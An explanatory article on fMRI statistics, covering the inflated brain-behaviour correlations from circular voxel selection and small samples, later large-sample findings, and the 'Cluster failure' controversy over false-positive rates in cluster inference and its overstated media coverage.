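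Vul and colleagues found that several researchers had gone beyond describing the correlations and made claims about their size, which the voxel selection had undermined. In a 2005 paper, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute compared a correlation from selected voxels with one from a questionnaire, and concluded that brain activity explained nearly five times as much variation (74% against 16%). A university press release quoted another researcher calling such correlations "insanely strong".

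Some defenders doubted that the size of a correlation mattered much. Vul and colleagues replied that a correlation of 0.1 could have many uninteresting causes. Anxious people may drink more coffee or breathe faster, for example, and both affect the BOLD signal. Lieberman countered that aspirin accounts for less than 1% of the variation in heart attacks and still saves lives. But the aspirin study was an experiment, and its comparison with a placebo showed that the drug caused the difference. A correlation between brain activity and a trait doesn't show what caused it, so its size matters more to what anyone can conclude.

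### The ceiling and the size of the bias

The reliability ceiling held up less well than the rest of the original argument. Lieberman objected that Vul and colleagues had applied an average reliability to individual studies, which is like concluding from an average grocery price of $3 that no item can cost $12. He said the questionnaire in the rejection study was far more reliable than that average, so a higher correlation was possible.

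Nichols and Poline found a more basic problem. The formula describes the correlation in a whole population, and correlations measured in small samples vary widely around that value. They estimated that the correlation in a sample of 25 people would usually fall within 0.4 of the true one, so a measured correlation of 0.9 was "entirely consistent" with a true one of 0.7. A more accurate formula, which they mention in a footnote, puts 0.9 just outside the 95% range for 25 people, which is about 0.42 to 0.86 when the true correlation is 0.7. With 12 people, the range is about 0.21 to 0.91, and many of the highest correlations came from studies that small.

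Vul and colleagues conceded that they had been "too casual" and that no particular correlation was impossible. They recast the ceiling of 0.74 as an expected value. One study might exceed it by luck or with an unusually good questionnaire, but when dozens do, it is reasonable to suspect selection. This weaker argument is sound, and the survey then provided direct evidence of selection.

Lieberman and colleagues also estimated the inflation. In the survey, correlations from nonindependent analyses averaged only about 0.12 higher than those from independent analyses, which they called a modest bias. Vul and colleagues gave good reasons to reject this estimate. The independent correlations were an unreliable baseline because journals tend to publish significant results, and in a small study only a large correlation is significant. The inflation also depends on each study's sample size, threshold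 and noise, so no single number could correct every study.

Lieberman and colleagues thought the independent correlations might even be too low. Choosing voxels that respond strongly in everyone tends to select voxels that vary little between people, which can weaken a correlation. They proposed an adjustment of about 0.13. Vul and colleagues checked this by comparing regions chosen by response with regions chosen only by anatomy, which should not have the problem. The difference was close to zero (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.06).

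Another dispute concerned how often noise alone could produce a correlation of 0.8. Lieberman and colleagues pointed out that the noise simulation used only 10 people, whereas the surveyed studies averaged 18. Among 10,000 independent noise voxels, about 27 would exceed 0.8 by chance with 10 people, compared with an average of about 0.3 with 18. Vul and colleagues replied that the studies that reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 people, and none had more than 16. With 12 people, about nine noise voxels would exceed 0.8.

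According to training slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which hosts the AFNI software, the correlations are biased upwards by an unknown amount but are not meaningless. That is fair, but the slides are wrong to add that a true correlation of zero can't produce a measured one of 0.8. This can easily happen in a study of 10 or 12 people with a loose threshold.

### Small samples and strict thresholds

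Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated, perhaps even more than Vul and colleagues supposed, but mainly blamed small samples and strict thresholds. He imagined a researcher who follows their advice and picks ten brain regions in advance. The true correlation with behaviour is 0.4 in every region, and the study has 20 people. With a threshold of p < 0.005 to correct for ten tests, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be significant. Only 13% of the tests would reach significance, and those correlations would average 0.69, so the researcher would overstate the effect despite having chosen the regions independently.

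Whole-brain searches typically use an even stricter threshold of 0.001. With 20 people, if the true correlation were 0.3, the significant results would average 0.73. The reported value would barely depend on the true one, because no measured correlation below about 0.65 could pass.

This can also give a misleading picture of how the brain works. Suppose neuroticism correlates at 0.3 with activity across half the brain. A study of 20 people would probably detect only one or two small spots, each with a correlation of about 0.75 to 0.80. A weak relationship spread over much of the brain would look like a strong one confined to a few places. The spots would also differ between studies, which could be mistaken for a disagreement about location.

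Yarkoni cited two studies from the same research group that fit this account. The first, with 14 people, found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 between a personality trait and activity in the anterior cingulate. The second, with 53 people, found a correlation of −0.28. He knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more people that had reported a correlation of 0.8. If correlations that strong were real, larger studies should have found them too.

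Vul and colleagues confirmed the pattern in their own survey, where smaller studies reported higher correlations whether or not the analysis was independent. They compared it to the file-drawer problem, in which researchers publish their significant results and leave the rest unpublished. A nonindependent analysis does this within a single study by reporting only the voxels with significant correlations and omitting thousands of others.

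The two explanations are less opposed than they sound. Inflation requires both noisy measurements, which small samples produce, and a threshold that keeps only the high ones. Yarkoni's researcher goes wrong only by reporting, or paying attention to, just the significant regions; the average over all ten would be about right. His example does show that besides choosing regions independently, researchers have to report every region they tested and study far more people. Yarkoni calculated that a study needs 60 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the 0.001 threshold.

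### An old error, and a common one

The statistician Nicole Lazar, in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), called the problem a type of selection bias that was neither new nor unique to fMRI. Vul and colleagues agreed and traced it back at least to 1950. At that time, psychologists often built a test by choosing the questions that best predicted some outcome, such as graduating from college, and then used the same data to report how well the test predicted that outcome. Edward Cureton dismissed such scores as "Baloney!" after getting an excellent one with completely random outcomes.

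*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from recordings of individual neurons. A treatment has no overall effect on how often the neurons fire, but the researchers notice that some fired more and others fired less. They split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and find that the quiet ones became more active. Noise alone can produce this result. It makes some neurons look quiet in the first measurement, and their next measurement will usually be closer to normal. An interpretability researcher makes a similar error by searching hundreds of attention heads for the best one, then reporting its score on the examples used in the search.

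Vul and colleagues suspected that the error was just as common outside social neuroscience. In a 2009 paper on circular analysis, Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one nonindependent analysis in 42% of them. A circular analysis may be incidental to a paper's main result or may exaggerate a real effect, so the 42% is not an estimate of how many papers reached false conclusions.

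### What large samples found

In 2009, nobody knew how strong the true correlations were, because few studies were large enough to measure them. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. Its main analysis correlated brain measures from 3,928 children with 41 other measures, mostly of cognitive ability and mental health. The brain measures were cortical thickness and how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together at rest.

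Marek and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.01, ignoring sign. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in a separate half of the sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. For studies of 25 people, about the median size in brain imaging, they put the 99% range of estimates at 0.52 above or below the true correlation, so two studies of that size could find strong correlations in opposite directions.

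These measures differ from those in the 2009 dispute, where people usually did an emotional or social task in the scanner. But Marek and colleagues also analysed 86 task contrasts and 39 behavioural measures from another of the datasets, and the correlations were similarly small. Unreliable measurement explains only part of the gap. In the children's data, the resting-state measure had a reliability of 0.48 and the cognitive test had a reliability of 0.90. The reliability formula implies that a measured correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a true one of about 0.24.

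Their results also support Yarkoni's point about strict thresholds. When true effects are this small, correcting for multiple comparisons leaves mainly the most exaggerated correlations, which are unlikely to replicate. A study would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 without correction, and about 9,500 with it. Even with nearly 2,000 people in each half of the sample, the top 1% of correlations in one half were 78% too high on average.

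Later work has mostly revised the claim that brain-wide association studies (BWAS) need thousands of people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argued that moderate samples can be enough for methods that combine many brain areas into one prediction. Marek and colleagues had themselves found that one such method predicted a measure of intelligence with a correlation of 0.39 in new people, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*, which used scans of the brain's wiring, replicated 21 of 58 associations using no more than 425 people to find them. Associations with stable traits replicated much more often than those with passing states.

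Study design also affects replicability. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, showed that recruiting more people from the extremes of a range strengthens a correlation. To detect the link between age and grey matter volume reliably, a study needed fewer than 100 people if it favoured the youngest and oldest, but about 200 if most were near the middle. Studies of personality would need far more people, because age has a much stronger relationship with the brain than most psychological traits do. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* adds that scanning each person for longer gives more reliable measurements. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, question the methods for estimating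 replicability from large datasets.

None of this work supports correlations of 0.8 for single regions. *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging* (2026) covers 63 studies with 52,979 people and corrects for the inflation that comes from searching many brain areas. For differences between people, most areas had a standardised effect below 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Detecting even some of the strongest local effects would take more than 500 people. Effects of a task within the same person were much larger and could be detected with fewer than 50 people. Correlations with personality, the subject of many of the disputed studies, are also well below 0.8. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* cites a study of personality and resting brain activity in 884 people, where the largest correlation was 0.27 and some results depended heavily on how the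 researchers had cleaned the data. *From big associations to big practices* reports little or no sign of a robust link between brain structure and personality in large samples.

### Whether the title was earned

The 2009 paper's central claim has held up well. None of the published replies disputed that selecting voxels by their correlation inflates the reported correlation, and studies with large samples suggest that the inflation was often severe. Those studies can't show how much any particular earlier result was exaggerated, because their tasks and questionnaires differed from the originals. That would take a reanalysis of the original data or a large replication.

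Other claims were too strong. The ceiling was not a hard limit. If the voxels survived a sound correction, the inflated coefficients are evidence of some correlation in that place, so Vul and colleagues were wrong to write that they "mean almost nothing". They also thought it quite possible that a considerable number of the relationships were "entirely illusory". The misread table makes this plausible for some papers, but they did not establish how many.

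Vul told Lehrer that "voodoo" was a humorous term for mysteriously high correlations that came from complicated and poorly described methods, and in that sense it fits. But many readers took it to mean that the findings were bogus, which the evidence did not support for the field as a whole. The published title's wording, "Puzzlingly high", was more accurate.

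## When the correction itself is wrong: false positives in cluster statistics

The researchers who misread Forman's table had used a cluster correction with the wrong settings. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson showed in *Cluster failure* (2016) that these corrections could also fail when used as intended. They used three popular software packages to analyze brain scans of resting people against the schedule of a task that nobody had done. With one common setting, most of the methods found a significant cluster in 15–40% of analyses, when the correction should have held that rate at 5%.

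### From voxels to clusters

Researchers test clusters because correcting voxel by voxel misses many weak effects. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that noise is less likely to push two neighbouring voxels over a threshold than one. A large enough group of neighbouring voxels can therefore be good evidence of an effect, even if none of them would survive correction alone.

The analyst first sets a cluster-defining threshold, which is the p-value a voxel must fall below to join a cluster. Common choices are 0.01 and 0.001, with no correction for the number of voxels. The software then groups adjacent surviving voxels into clusters. It keeps a cluster only if noise would produce one that large, anywhere in the brain, in fewer than 5% of studies. A significant cluster is evidence of an effect somewhere inside it, but doesn't show which of its voxels are active.

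SPM and FSL calculate the null distribution with random field theory, which treats a map of pure noise as a smooth random landscape. Setting a threshold is like flooding the landscape until only islands remain, and the theory predicts how many islands there will be and how large. As Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, explain, the prediction uses approximations for the number of clusters and the total volume above the threshold. Call the expected number of clusters *m* and the expected number of voxels above the threshold *N*. In the basic version for a three-dimensional image, the probability that a given noise cluster has at least *k* voxels is

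*P*(*k*) = exp(−*βk*^(2/3)), where *β* = (1.33 × *m*/*N*)^(2/3)

The probability that the brain contains at least one cluster that large is 1 − exp(−*m* × *P*(*k*)).

Suppose a brain image has 60,000 voxels, each 3 mm wide, with noise about as smooth as a 9 mm filter would make it. At a threshold of 0.001, about 60 voxels pass by chance, and the theory predicts that they form about 19 clusters. A cluster then needs at least 35 voxels to be significant. At a threshold of 0.01, about 600 voxels pass, in about 77 clusters, and the minimum size rises to 117 voxels.

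AFNI finds the minimum cluster size by simulation. Its program 3dClustSim fills thousands of volumes with random numbers, smooths them to match the real data, applies the threshold and records how often clusters of each size appear.

### Two wrong assumptions about noise

At the time of the study, both approaches assumed that the noise in two voxels becomes less similar with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. If *r* is the distance between them and *b* sets the width of the curve, the correlation is exp(−*r*²/2*b*²). This falls almost to zero within a couple of centimetres. In real scans the correlation falls quickly at first, but then has a long tail. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, who maintain that package, found that a mixture of two curves usually fits well:

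*a* × exp(−*r*²/2*b*²) + (1 − *a*) × exp(−*r*/*c*)

With *a* = 0.6, *b* = 4 mm and *c* = 10 mm, the two formulas nearly agree at a distance of 5 mm, where the correlation is 0.46 for the Gaussian and 0.52 for the mixture. At 15 mm the Gaussian gives 0.0009 and the mixture gives 0.09, about a hundred times as much. Noise with a long tail forms large clusters more often than the software calculates, so the minimum cluster size is too small. The tail can't come only from brain activity, because it also appears in scans of phantoms, the inanimate objects used to test scanners.

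A low threshold makes this error worse because it produces larger clusters. In the example above, a ball of 35 voxels would be about 12 mm across and a ball of 117 voxels about 18 mm, so the larger ball depends more on the part of the curve that the Gaussian gets wrong. Cox and colleagues checked this by calculating the minimum cluster size for 198 people, once with a Gaussian curve and once with the mixture. The mixture required much larger clusters than the Gaussian at 0.01, but the difference was far smaller at 0.001.

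Flandin and Friston, who work on SPM, instead blame the use of low thresholds. Random field theory's formulas for the number and size of clusters are approximations that hold only at high thresholds. At low thresholds, separate peaks merge into one cluster, so Flandin and Friston suggest as a rule of thumb that the threshold is probably too low if clusters have more than one peak. In their view, the failure at 0.01 was well known and is what the theory predicts. This can't be the whole explanation, because AFNI's simulations don't use those approximations and also failed at 0.01.

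The second assumption was that noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain, but it is generally smoother in grey matter than in white matter. It is especially smooth in some regions, including the posterior cingulate, near the back of the brain's midline. Smoother noise forms larger clusters, so a single minimum cluster size is too lenient where noise is smoother and too strict where it is rougher. Eklund and colleagues mapped the false clusters from thousands of analyses and found the most in the posterior cingulate and the fewest in white matter.

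### Building the null distribution from the data

A permutation test avoids both assumptions. It works as it does for single voxels, except that on each reshuffle the analyst records the size of the largest cluster instead of the highest test statistic.

Suppose a study compares ten anxious people with ten calm people. The software shuffles the "anxious" and "calm" labels at least 1,000 times, computes a new map each time, and applies the cluster-defining threshold to it. If only 5% of the shuffled maps have a cluster larger than 90 voxels, any cluster in the real map with more than 90 voxels is significant.

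Recording only the largest cluster controls the familywise error rate. A map contains at least one false positive exactly when its largest cluster exceeds the cut-off, and when anxiety has no effect this happens in about 5% of studies. The analyst doesn't need to know how many independent tests the brain amounts to. Each person's map also stays intact during the shuffling, so the long-range correlations and the unusually smooth regions appear in the shuffled maps just as they do in the real one. (False positives will still tend to occur in the smooth regions, because the cut-off is the same everywhere.)

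The test also has assumptions. Shuffling labels requires that the people in the two groups be interchangeable if there is no effect. With only one group, there are no labels to shuffle, so the software instead reverses the sign of some people's maps at random, turning an increase in activity into a decrease. This is valid only if noise is equally likely to raise or lower a value by a given amount.

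Flandin and Friston prefer formula-based tests to permutation tests for several reasons. When its assumptions are correct, a formula-based test detects at least as many real effects. It also gives the same answer every time, runs faster and handles complicated models better. The first advantage matters most, but it disappears if the test detects more effects only because its error rate is too high.

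### Three million analyses of resting brains

To measure how often the packages produced false positives, Eklund and colleagues needed realistic scans with no task effect. They used public scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner: 198 in Beijing, 198 in Cambridge and 103 in Oulu. They then analysed the scans as though the people had been doing a task, using four invented schedules. Task and rest alternated every 10 seconds in one schedule and every 30 seconds in another. The other two had events of 1–4 seconds with short rests between them.

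Each analysis used 20 or 40 people drawn at random. Some analyses tested whether the group as a whole responded to the invented task (a one-sample test). Others split the people into two groups and tested whether the groups differed (a two-sample test). Any significant result counted as a false positive.

They combined the three sites and four schedules with four amounts of smoothing, two group sizes and the two kinds of test, for 192 combinations. They analysed each combination with five tools from the three packages and three ways of setting the threshold, and repeated every analysis with 1,000 random draws. That makes 2.88 million analyses, and they also ran permutation tests. With 1,000 repetitions, a correct method should give a measured error rate between 3.65% and 6.35% about 95% of the time.

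When the formula-based methods tested each voxel separately, their familywise error rates were usually at or below the accepted 5%. The rates were often well below it, so the methods controlled false positives but were likely to miss real effects. Cox and colleagues summarised the published results for clusters, leaving out FSL's FLAME1 method. At a threshold of 0.001, most error rates were between 5% and 15%. At 0.01, most were between 15% and 40%, and the highest was 70%.

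The permutation test had an error rate of about 5% for both voxels and clusters in all the two-sample tests, but its error rate reached 40% in some one-sample tests. Cox and colleagues point out that this figure and the 70% come from the same set of results. Some of the 70% may therefore reflect a problem with the scans rather than with the formulas.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson also tested the popular ten-voxel rule. In *Can Parametric Statistical Methods Be Trusted for fMRI Based Group Studies?* (2015), an earlier version of their study with two of the three sites, the rule produced a false cluster in 50–90% of analyses with every tool except FLAME1, even though they used a stricter voxel threshold (0.001) than Lieberman and Cunningham (0.005). Cox and colleagues object that the voxels in this test were only 2 mm wide, so ten of them filled about the same volume as 1.3 voxels in Lieberman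 and Cunningham's simulation. That is true, but it is also a good reason not to count voxels without considering their size.

Brown and Behrmann, in *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, describe the 2016 study as the first to test fMRI statistics on large-scale experimental data instead of simulations. Eklund and other colleagues had already done something similar in 2012 with 1,484 resting scans, but only in SPM and for one person at a time. *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses* (Woo, Krishnan and Wager, 2014) had also already warned about lenient thresholds, and recommended a default no more lenient than 0.001.

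Many researchers used a more lenient cluster-defining threshold because it was their software's default. In 2015, the default was 0.001 in SPM and 0.01 in FSL, while AFNI had none. In a review of 484 studies cited in the 2015 preprint, about 70% of SPM users used 0.001 and about 65% of FSL users used 0.01.

### The programming error in AFNI

While testing the packages, Eklund and colleagues found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI's 3dClustSim. When the program smoothed its simulated noise, it averaged voxels near the edge of the volume with zeros from outside it. This made the noise too weak at the edges, so large clusters appeared there too rarely and the program set the minimum cluster size slightly too low. AFNI's developers fixed the bug in May 2015. In one example from the preprint, the corrected program required clusters 15% larger.

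The 2016 paper said that AFNI had "particularly high" error rates, and blamed the bug and the way AFNI estimated smoothness. To measure the bug's effect, Cox and colleagues repeated part of the study using the Beijing scans, with 1,000 two-sample tests for each setting. The bug had added about 3–5 percentage points to the error rate at a threshold of 0.01, and no more than 1–2 points at 0.001. After the fix, the error rates at 0.01 were still far too high. They also found that even with the bug, AFNI had performed about as well as SPM and FSL's simpler method in the original results.

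The bug was therefore a small part of the problem at 0.01, where replacing the Gaussian curve with the mixture made much more difference than fixing the bug. At 0.001 the two changes had about the same effect, but there was less to correct. Even with both changes, the error rate remained above 5% for the designs that alternated blocks of task and rest. Cox and colleagues suspect that this is partly because slow fluctuations in the noise are smoother than fast ones. They also added a permutation test to AFNI, and all the error rates they measured with it were consistent with 5%.

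In their letter *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) also objected to the emphasis on the 70% figure, arguing that a median or range describes a method better than its worst result. The typical rates are the better summary, but at 15–40% they are still at least three times what they should be.

### Is a resting brain really a null?

Resting people daydream, breathe and sometimes fidget, and a set of brain regions called the default network is most active when people have nothing to do. In a 2016 editorial in *Cognitive Neuroscience*, Slotnick argued that resting scans reflect this network's activity and so are not null data. If so, some of the "false" positives could be real brain activity.

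In *A defense of using resting-state fMRI as null data*, Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017) accepted that resting scans contain a lot of structure. They replied that the noise in task scans has similar structure, and that software for analysing task scans should be able to handle it.

The two-sample tests provide a stronger answer to Slotnick's objection. When researchers divide healthy people into two groups at random, both groups have default networks, so the null hypothesis of no difference between the groups is true whatever the people were thinking about. The formula-based cluster tests still found too many differences at 0.01, while the permutation test found about the right number in the same scans. The objection therefore can't explain the main result.

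This objection has more force against the one-sample tests, which assume that resting activity doesn't follow the invented schedule. Flandin and Friston made a related criticism. Eklund and colleagues had given every subject the same schedule, so any fluctuation at the same moment in every scan, such as the signal settling when the scanner starts, could look like a response to the task. Flandin and Friston noted that even the permutation test had failed here, and concluded that the effect was really in the data.

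The preprint also compared the two approaches on four sets of real task data. In one, a cluster had a corrected p-value of 0.018 under FSL's formula but 0.249 under a permutation test. Nobody knows which effects in those studies were real, so the comparison can't give an error rate, but it shows that the two methods can disagree badly outside resting scans.

### Voxel size as a hidden setting

Flandin and Friston also repeated one of the two-sample analyses with a threshold of 0.001 and found acceptable error rates, but they had changed the voxel size too. When software warps each brain onto the standard template, it redraws the image on a new grid, and the analyst chooses the size of the new voxels. Eklund and colleagues had used 2 mm, the default in SPM and FSL, while Flandin and Friston used 3 mm, which was closer to the voxel size of the original scans.

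The choice of voxel size should hardly matter, since redrawing an image on a finer grid adds no information. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, tested this on 47 resting scans with original voxels of 3 × 3 × 4 mm. They redrew each scan on several grids, the finest with 1 mm voxels, and analysed it in SPM with an invented task. In all 47, smaller voxels led to smaller corrected p-values. They followed one cluster in each person, and its p-value fell on average to less than half the original. The same thing happened when they analysed the 47 people as a group.

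SPM also estimated that the noise was less smooth on the finer grids. This probably explains the result, because under random field theory, rougher noise produces smaller clusters by chance, so a cluster of the same physical size gets a lower p-value. Mueller and colleagues didn't measure how much the overall error rate changed. They worried that researchers might keep shrinking the voxels until a result became significant. Their finding also means that Flandin and Friston's reassuring result doesn't necessarily apply to studies that used the default grid.

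### The follow-up with new tasks and cleaner scans

Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, responded to the complaints about the invented tasks by testing two new designs. Each had two pretend tasks instead of one, with longer rests between events, and the analysis tested for a difference between the tasks. One design gave everyone the same schedule, while the other varied the order and timing for each person, as Flandin and Friston's criticism required. Neither design lowered the error rates, and the one with individual schedules did slightly worse, if anything. They also pointed out that the data they used had never included the first five images of each scan, when the signal is still settling.

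They also investigated why the permutation test had failed in one-sample analyses, most severely with the Oulu scans. They tried several remedies, including transforming the data to make the noise more symmetrical, reducing the influence of outliers and correcting more thoroughly for head movement. Some worked for certain settings, but none worked for all of them.

Mapping the false clusters made the explanation clearer. Many in the Oulu scans lay close to the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain. Signals from this vein and other sources outside the nerve cells happened to match the invented schedules, and they appeared in the same place in many people. In a one-sample test, such an artefact looks like a response to the task, whereas a two-sample test is largely immune because an artefact shared by both groups cancels out.

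Heartbeat and breathing can both produce such signals, but the public data included no recordings of either, so the team couldn't model them directly. Instead, they used ICA FIX, a program that separates each scan into components and removes those that a trained classifier identifies as noise. The Beijing error rates were nearly correct already and improved further. For Cambridge, the team also had to switch to a two-sided test, which looks for decreases in activity as well as increases. For Oulu, they had to label components from ten people by hand and retrain the classifier on them. The permutation test then had an error rate of about 5% at all three sites.

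This is good evidence that artefacts caused the failure, although the team checked it at only one smoothing level. They also chose this solution after trying several others on the same scans, so a test on new scans would be more convincing.

Flandin and Friston were therefore partly right about the one-sample tests, since the scans did contain a consistent signal. But the signal came at least partly from veins, so a researcher who reported it as a response to a task would still have been wrong. A permutation test can't prevent this mistake, because it only shows that a signal is unlikely to be random noise.

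FSL's formula-based test still had error rates that were too high on the cleaned scans, and making the test two-sided raised them further. Eklund and colleagues found a likely reason in another 18,000 analyses of the uncleaned scans. If corrected p-values were accurate, results below 0.01 would be one-fifth as common as results below 0.05. Even at the stricter cluster-defining threshold of 0.001, they were 69% as common, so a very small corrected p-value from a formula was weaker evidence than it seemed.

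### Choosing data that lack the effect

Eklund and colleagues' method works for almost any analysis. Researchers take realistic data that they know lack the effect, run the entire analysis on them and count how often they get a false positive. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they apply their methods to networks with random weights. Such tests can expose problems that nobody thought to look for, including bugs, bad defaults and steps that work separately but fail together.

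It is hard to be sure that the effect is absent. Researchers can be sure with simulated data, but a simulation contains only the kinds of noise its designers thought of. AFNI's simulations assumed Gaussian noise, so running more of them would not have revealed the long tail. Real scans contain every kind of noise, and some of it, like the signal from the vein, may be hard to tell from an effect. Random assignment to groups avoids much of this problem, which is why the two-sample results are the most convincing part of the study.

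Null data can also make a method look safer than it is. FSL's default group method, FLAME1, had very low error rates in the resting scans, often below 5%. It estimates how much people differ in their response to a task, and this estimate can't fall below zero. In resting scans nobody responds to the invented task, so the true value is zero and any error makes the estimate too high, which makes the test too conservative. When Eklund and colleagues compared groups using real task scans, in which people did differ in their responses, FLAME1 had about the same error rate as FSL's simpler method.

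### What researchers do now

All three packages now support permutation tests for group studies: SPM through the SnPM add-on, FSL through its randomise program, and AFNI through 3dttest++. Computing time is less of an obstacle than it used to be. For the 2015 preprint, Eklund and colleagues ran 384,000 permutation tests in about 15 days on one desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. They estimated that randomise would have taken 10 to 30 years.

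Permutation is harder to apply to complicated designs, such as studies that scan the same people repeatedly and have some scans missing. For these, Cox and colleagues recommended simulations with the long-tailed noise model and a cluster-defining threshold of 0.001 or 0.002. Researchers still use 3dClustSim this way. In *3dLMEr, 3dClustsim and Clusterize*, a question on AFNI's help forum, for example, Aude asks how to apply its results to a model of change over time in two or more groups.

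Some researchers also defend formula-based cluster tests for simpler studies, provided that the threshold is 0.001. Mehler, in *Journal Club on “Cluster Failure”*, argues that a slightly higher error rate can be acceptable if it helps detect small effects. Mehler also cites a reanalysis suggesting that these tests keep the false discovery rate at about 5%, even though their familywise error rate is higher. This position is reasonable as long as researchers report which error rate they are controlling.

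Gang Chen, one of AFNI's developers, has become more sceptical of cluster thresholds in general. In another forum discussion, *3dLME cluster thresholding*, Chen complains that the usual approach wrongly treats the brain as uniform, penalises results too harshly and ignores missed effects. Chen recommends that researchers emphasise the strongest results and leave the weaker ones visible ("highlight, but don't hide"). Taylor and colleagues, who include several AFNI developers, displayed their second salmon this way.

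## How the cluster finding was overstated and corrected

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson had strong evidence that a common way of testing clusters produced too many false positives. But in the opening summary of their 2016 paper, they wrote that their results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", which was roughly the number of fMRI papers ever published. The Register (2016) quoted the line within days.

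The sentence combined three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The team had used resting scans to show that the method has an inflated error rate. Establishing how many papers used the method requires a survey of the literature, and establishing that those papers reached false conclusions requires examining the papers themselves.

### The sentence and the headlines

In the introduction to their 2015 preprint, Eklund and colleagues mentioned "some 28,000 published papers" only to show how popular fMRI was. In the 2016 paper, they used a larger count of the same literature, 40,000, in a sentence about validity. Nichols explained in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) that he and his co-authors had wanted to convey the importance of the field, and had used the size of the whole literature as the number of studies affected. The number also appeared later in the paper,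 in a passage that Smithsonian Magazine quoted: "It is not feasible to redo 40,000 fMRI studies".

In *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*, the anonymous fMRI researcher who blogs as Neuroskeptic (2016) collected some of the headlines, including Wired's report that a software bug "calls 15 years of research into question" and ScienceAlert's comment "This is huge." PBS's science programme NOVA wrote of "a bug that jeopardizes 40,000 studies", and that wording is still on the PBS website. IBTimes UK's headline, *15 years of brain research has been invalidated by a software bug*, presented the invalidation as certain.

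The 15 years in the headlines was the age of a programming error in AFNI, which had only a small effect on the results. Few studies used AFNI: it accounted for 57 of 480 in a breakdown that Eklund and colleagues obtained from an earlier survey. The headlines thus combined the age of a minor bug in one package with the output of the entire field. The main problem was the software's assumptions about noise, which were not a bug. In their 2017 reply to critics, Eklund and colleagues called the media's focus on the bug unfortunate. They also conceded that quoting the highest error rate they had found, 70%, had led to "a too pessimistic view".

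Journalists made up the importance of the bug, but the figure of 40,000 studies came from the paper. The autism researcher Kevin Pelphrey made this point in *Reckless report exaggerates flaws in brain scan software* (2016), and reported that the claim was already causing harm. Reviewers and editors who believed that fMRI usually gives false results had sent comments to one of Pelphrey's students and several colleagues.

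### The correction

The paper appeared online on 28 June 2016. On 6 July, Nichols wrote in a blog post that "there is one number I regret: 40,000", and gave a rough estimate of how many papers were affected. The team also asked the journal, *PNAS*, to change both sentences. *PNAS* at first declined, on the grounds that the changes corrected an interpretation rather than a fact, so Nichols posted the correction on PubMed Commons, a public comment site for scientific papers. By 19 July the journal had reversed its decision, and it published the correction in August.

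In the corrected summary, the results cast doubt on the validity of "a number of fMRI studies" and may affect the interpretation of "weakly significant" results. The second change matters as much as the first, because strong results are less likely to depend on a biased p-value. The correction also reduced the other sentence to the claim that researchers probably can't redo the problematic analyses, because so few of the data were archived or shared.

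The journal's first answer is hard to defend, because the number of papers that used a method is a matter of fact, and the original figure was off by a factor of about ten for the worst setting.

### From an error rate to false conclusions

The 70% figure was the share of analyses that found at least one false cluster under the worst combination of settings. Neuroskeptic and Mehler warned that this is not the share of findings that are false. Pelphrey confused the two when accusing the team of exaggeration, writing that they "claim that 70 percent of positive findings generated by fMRI are false."

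When a study reports many clusters, the chance that at least one is false can be much higher than the share that are false. *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?* (Reimers, 2016) reports Avniel Ghuman's estimate that a typical affected study contains between 0.3 and 1.2 false positives. If false clusters occur independently, those averages give a 26% (1 − *e*^−0.3) to 70% chance of at least one per study, which agrees well with the measured error rates. Reimers says that most studies report several dozen active regions. In a study with 30, an average of 1.2 false ones would be 4% of the total. A study whose main claim rests on a single cluster is much more vulnerable to a false positive.

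The share of positive studies that are wrong also depends on how often researchers look for effects that exist. Suppose 100 studies each look for one effect, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists and a 25% chance of reporting a false cluster if it doesn't. If the effect is real in 90 of the studies, 72 find it and two or three of the other ten report a false cluster, so about 3% of the positive studies are wrong. If it is real in only 10, eight find it and about 22 of the others report a false cluster, so about 74% of the positive studies are wrong.

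An inflated false positive rate makes positive results less reliable, but it can't by itself show how many published conclusions are false. If the effect is real in half the studies, and those studies detect it 80% of the time, raising the false positive rate from 5% to 25% raises the share of positive studies that are wrong from 6% to 24%. The resting scans can supply only the 25% in this calculation. Nobody knows how often the effect is real, or how often studies detect it, for fMRI as a whole.

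### How many papers used the method

Nichols estimated the number of affected papers by starting with the whole literature and multiplying by a series of proportions:

| Papers counted | Proportion kept | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Mention fMRI in the title or abstract | – | 40,000 |
| Contain original data | 0.80 | 32,000 |
| Correct for multiple comparisons | 0.59 | 18,880 |
| Use cluster inference | 0.79 | about 14,900 |
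| Use a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 or looser | 0.24 | about 3,600 |

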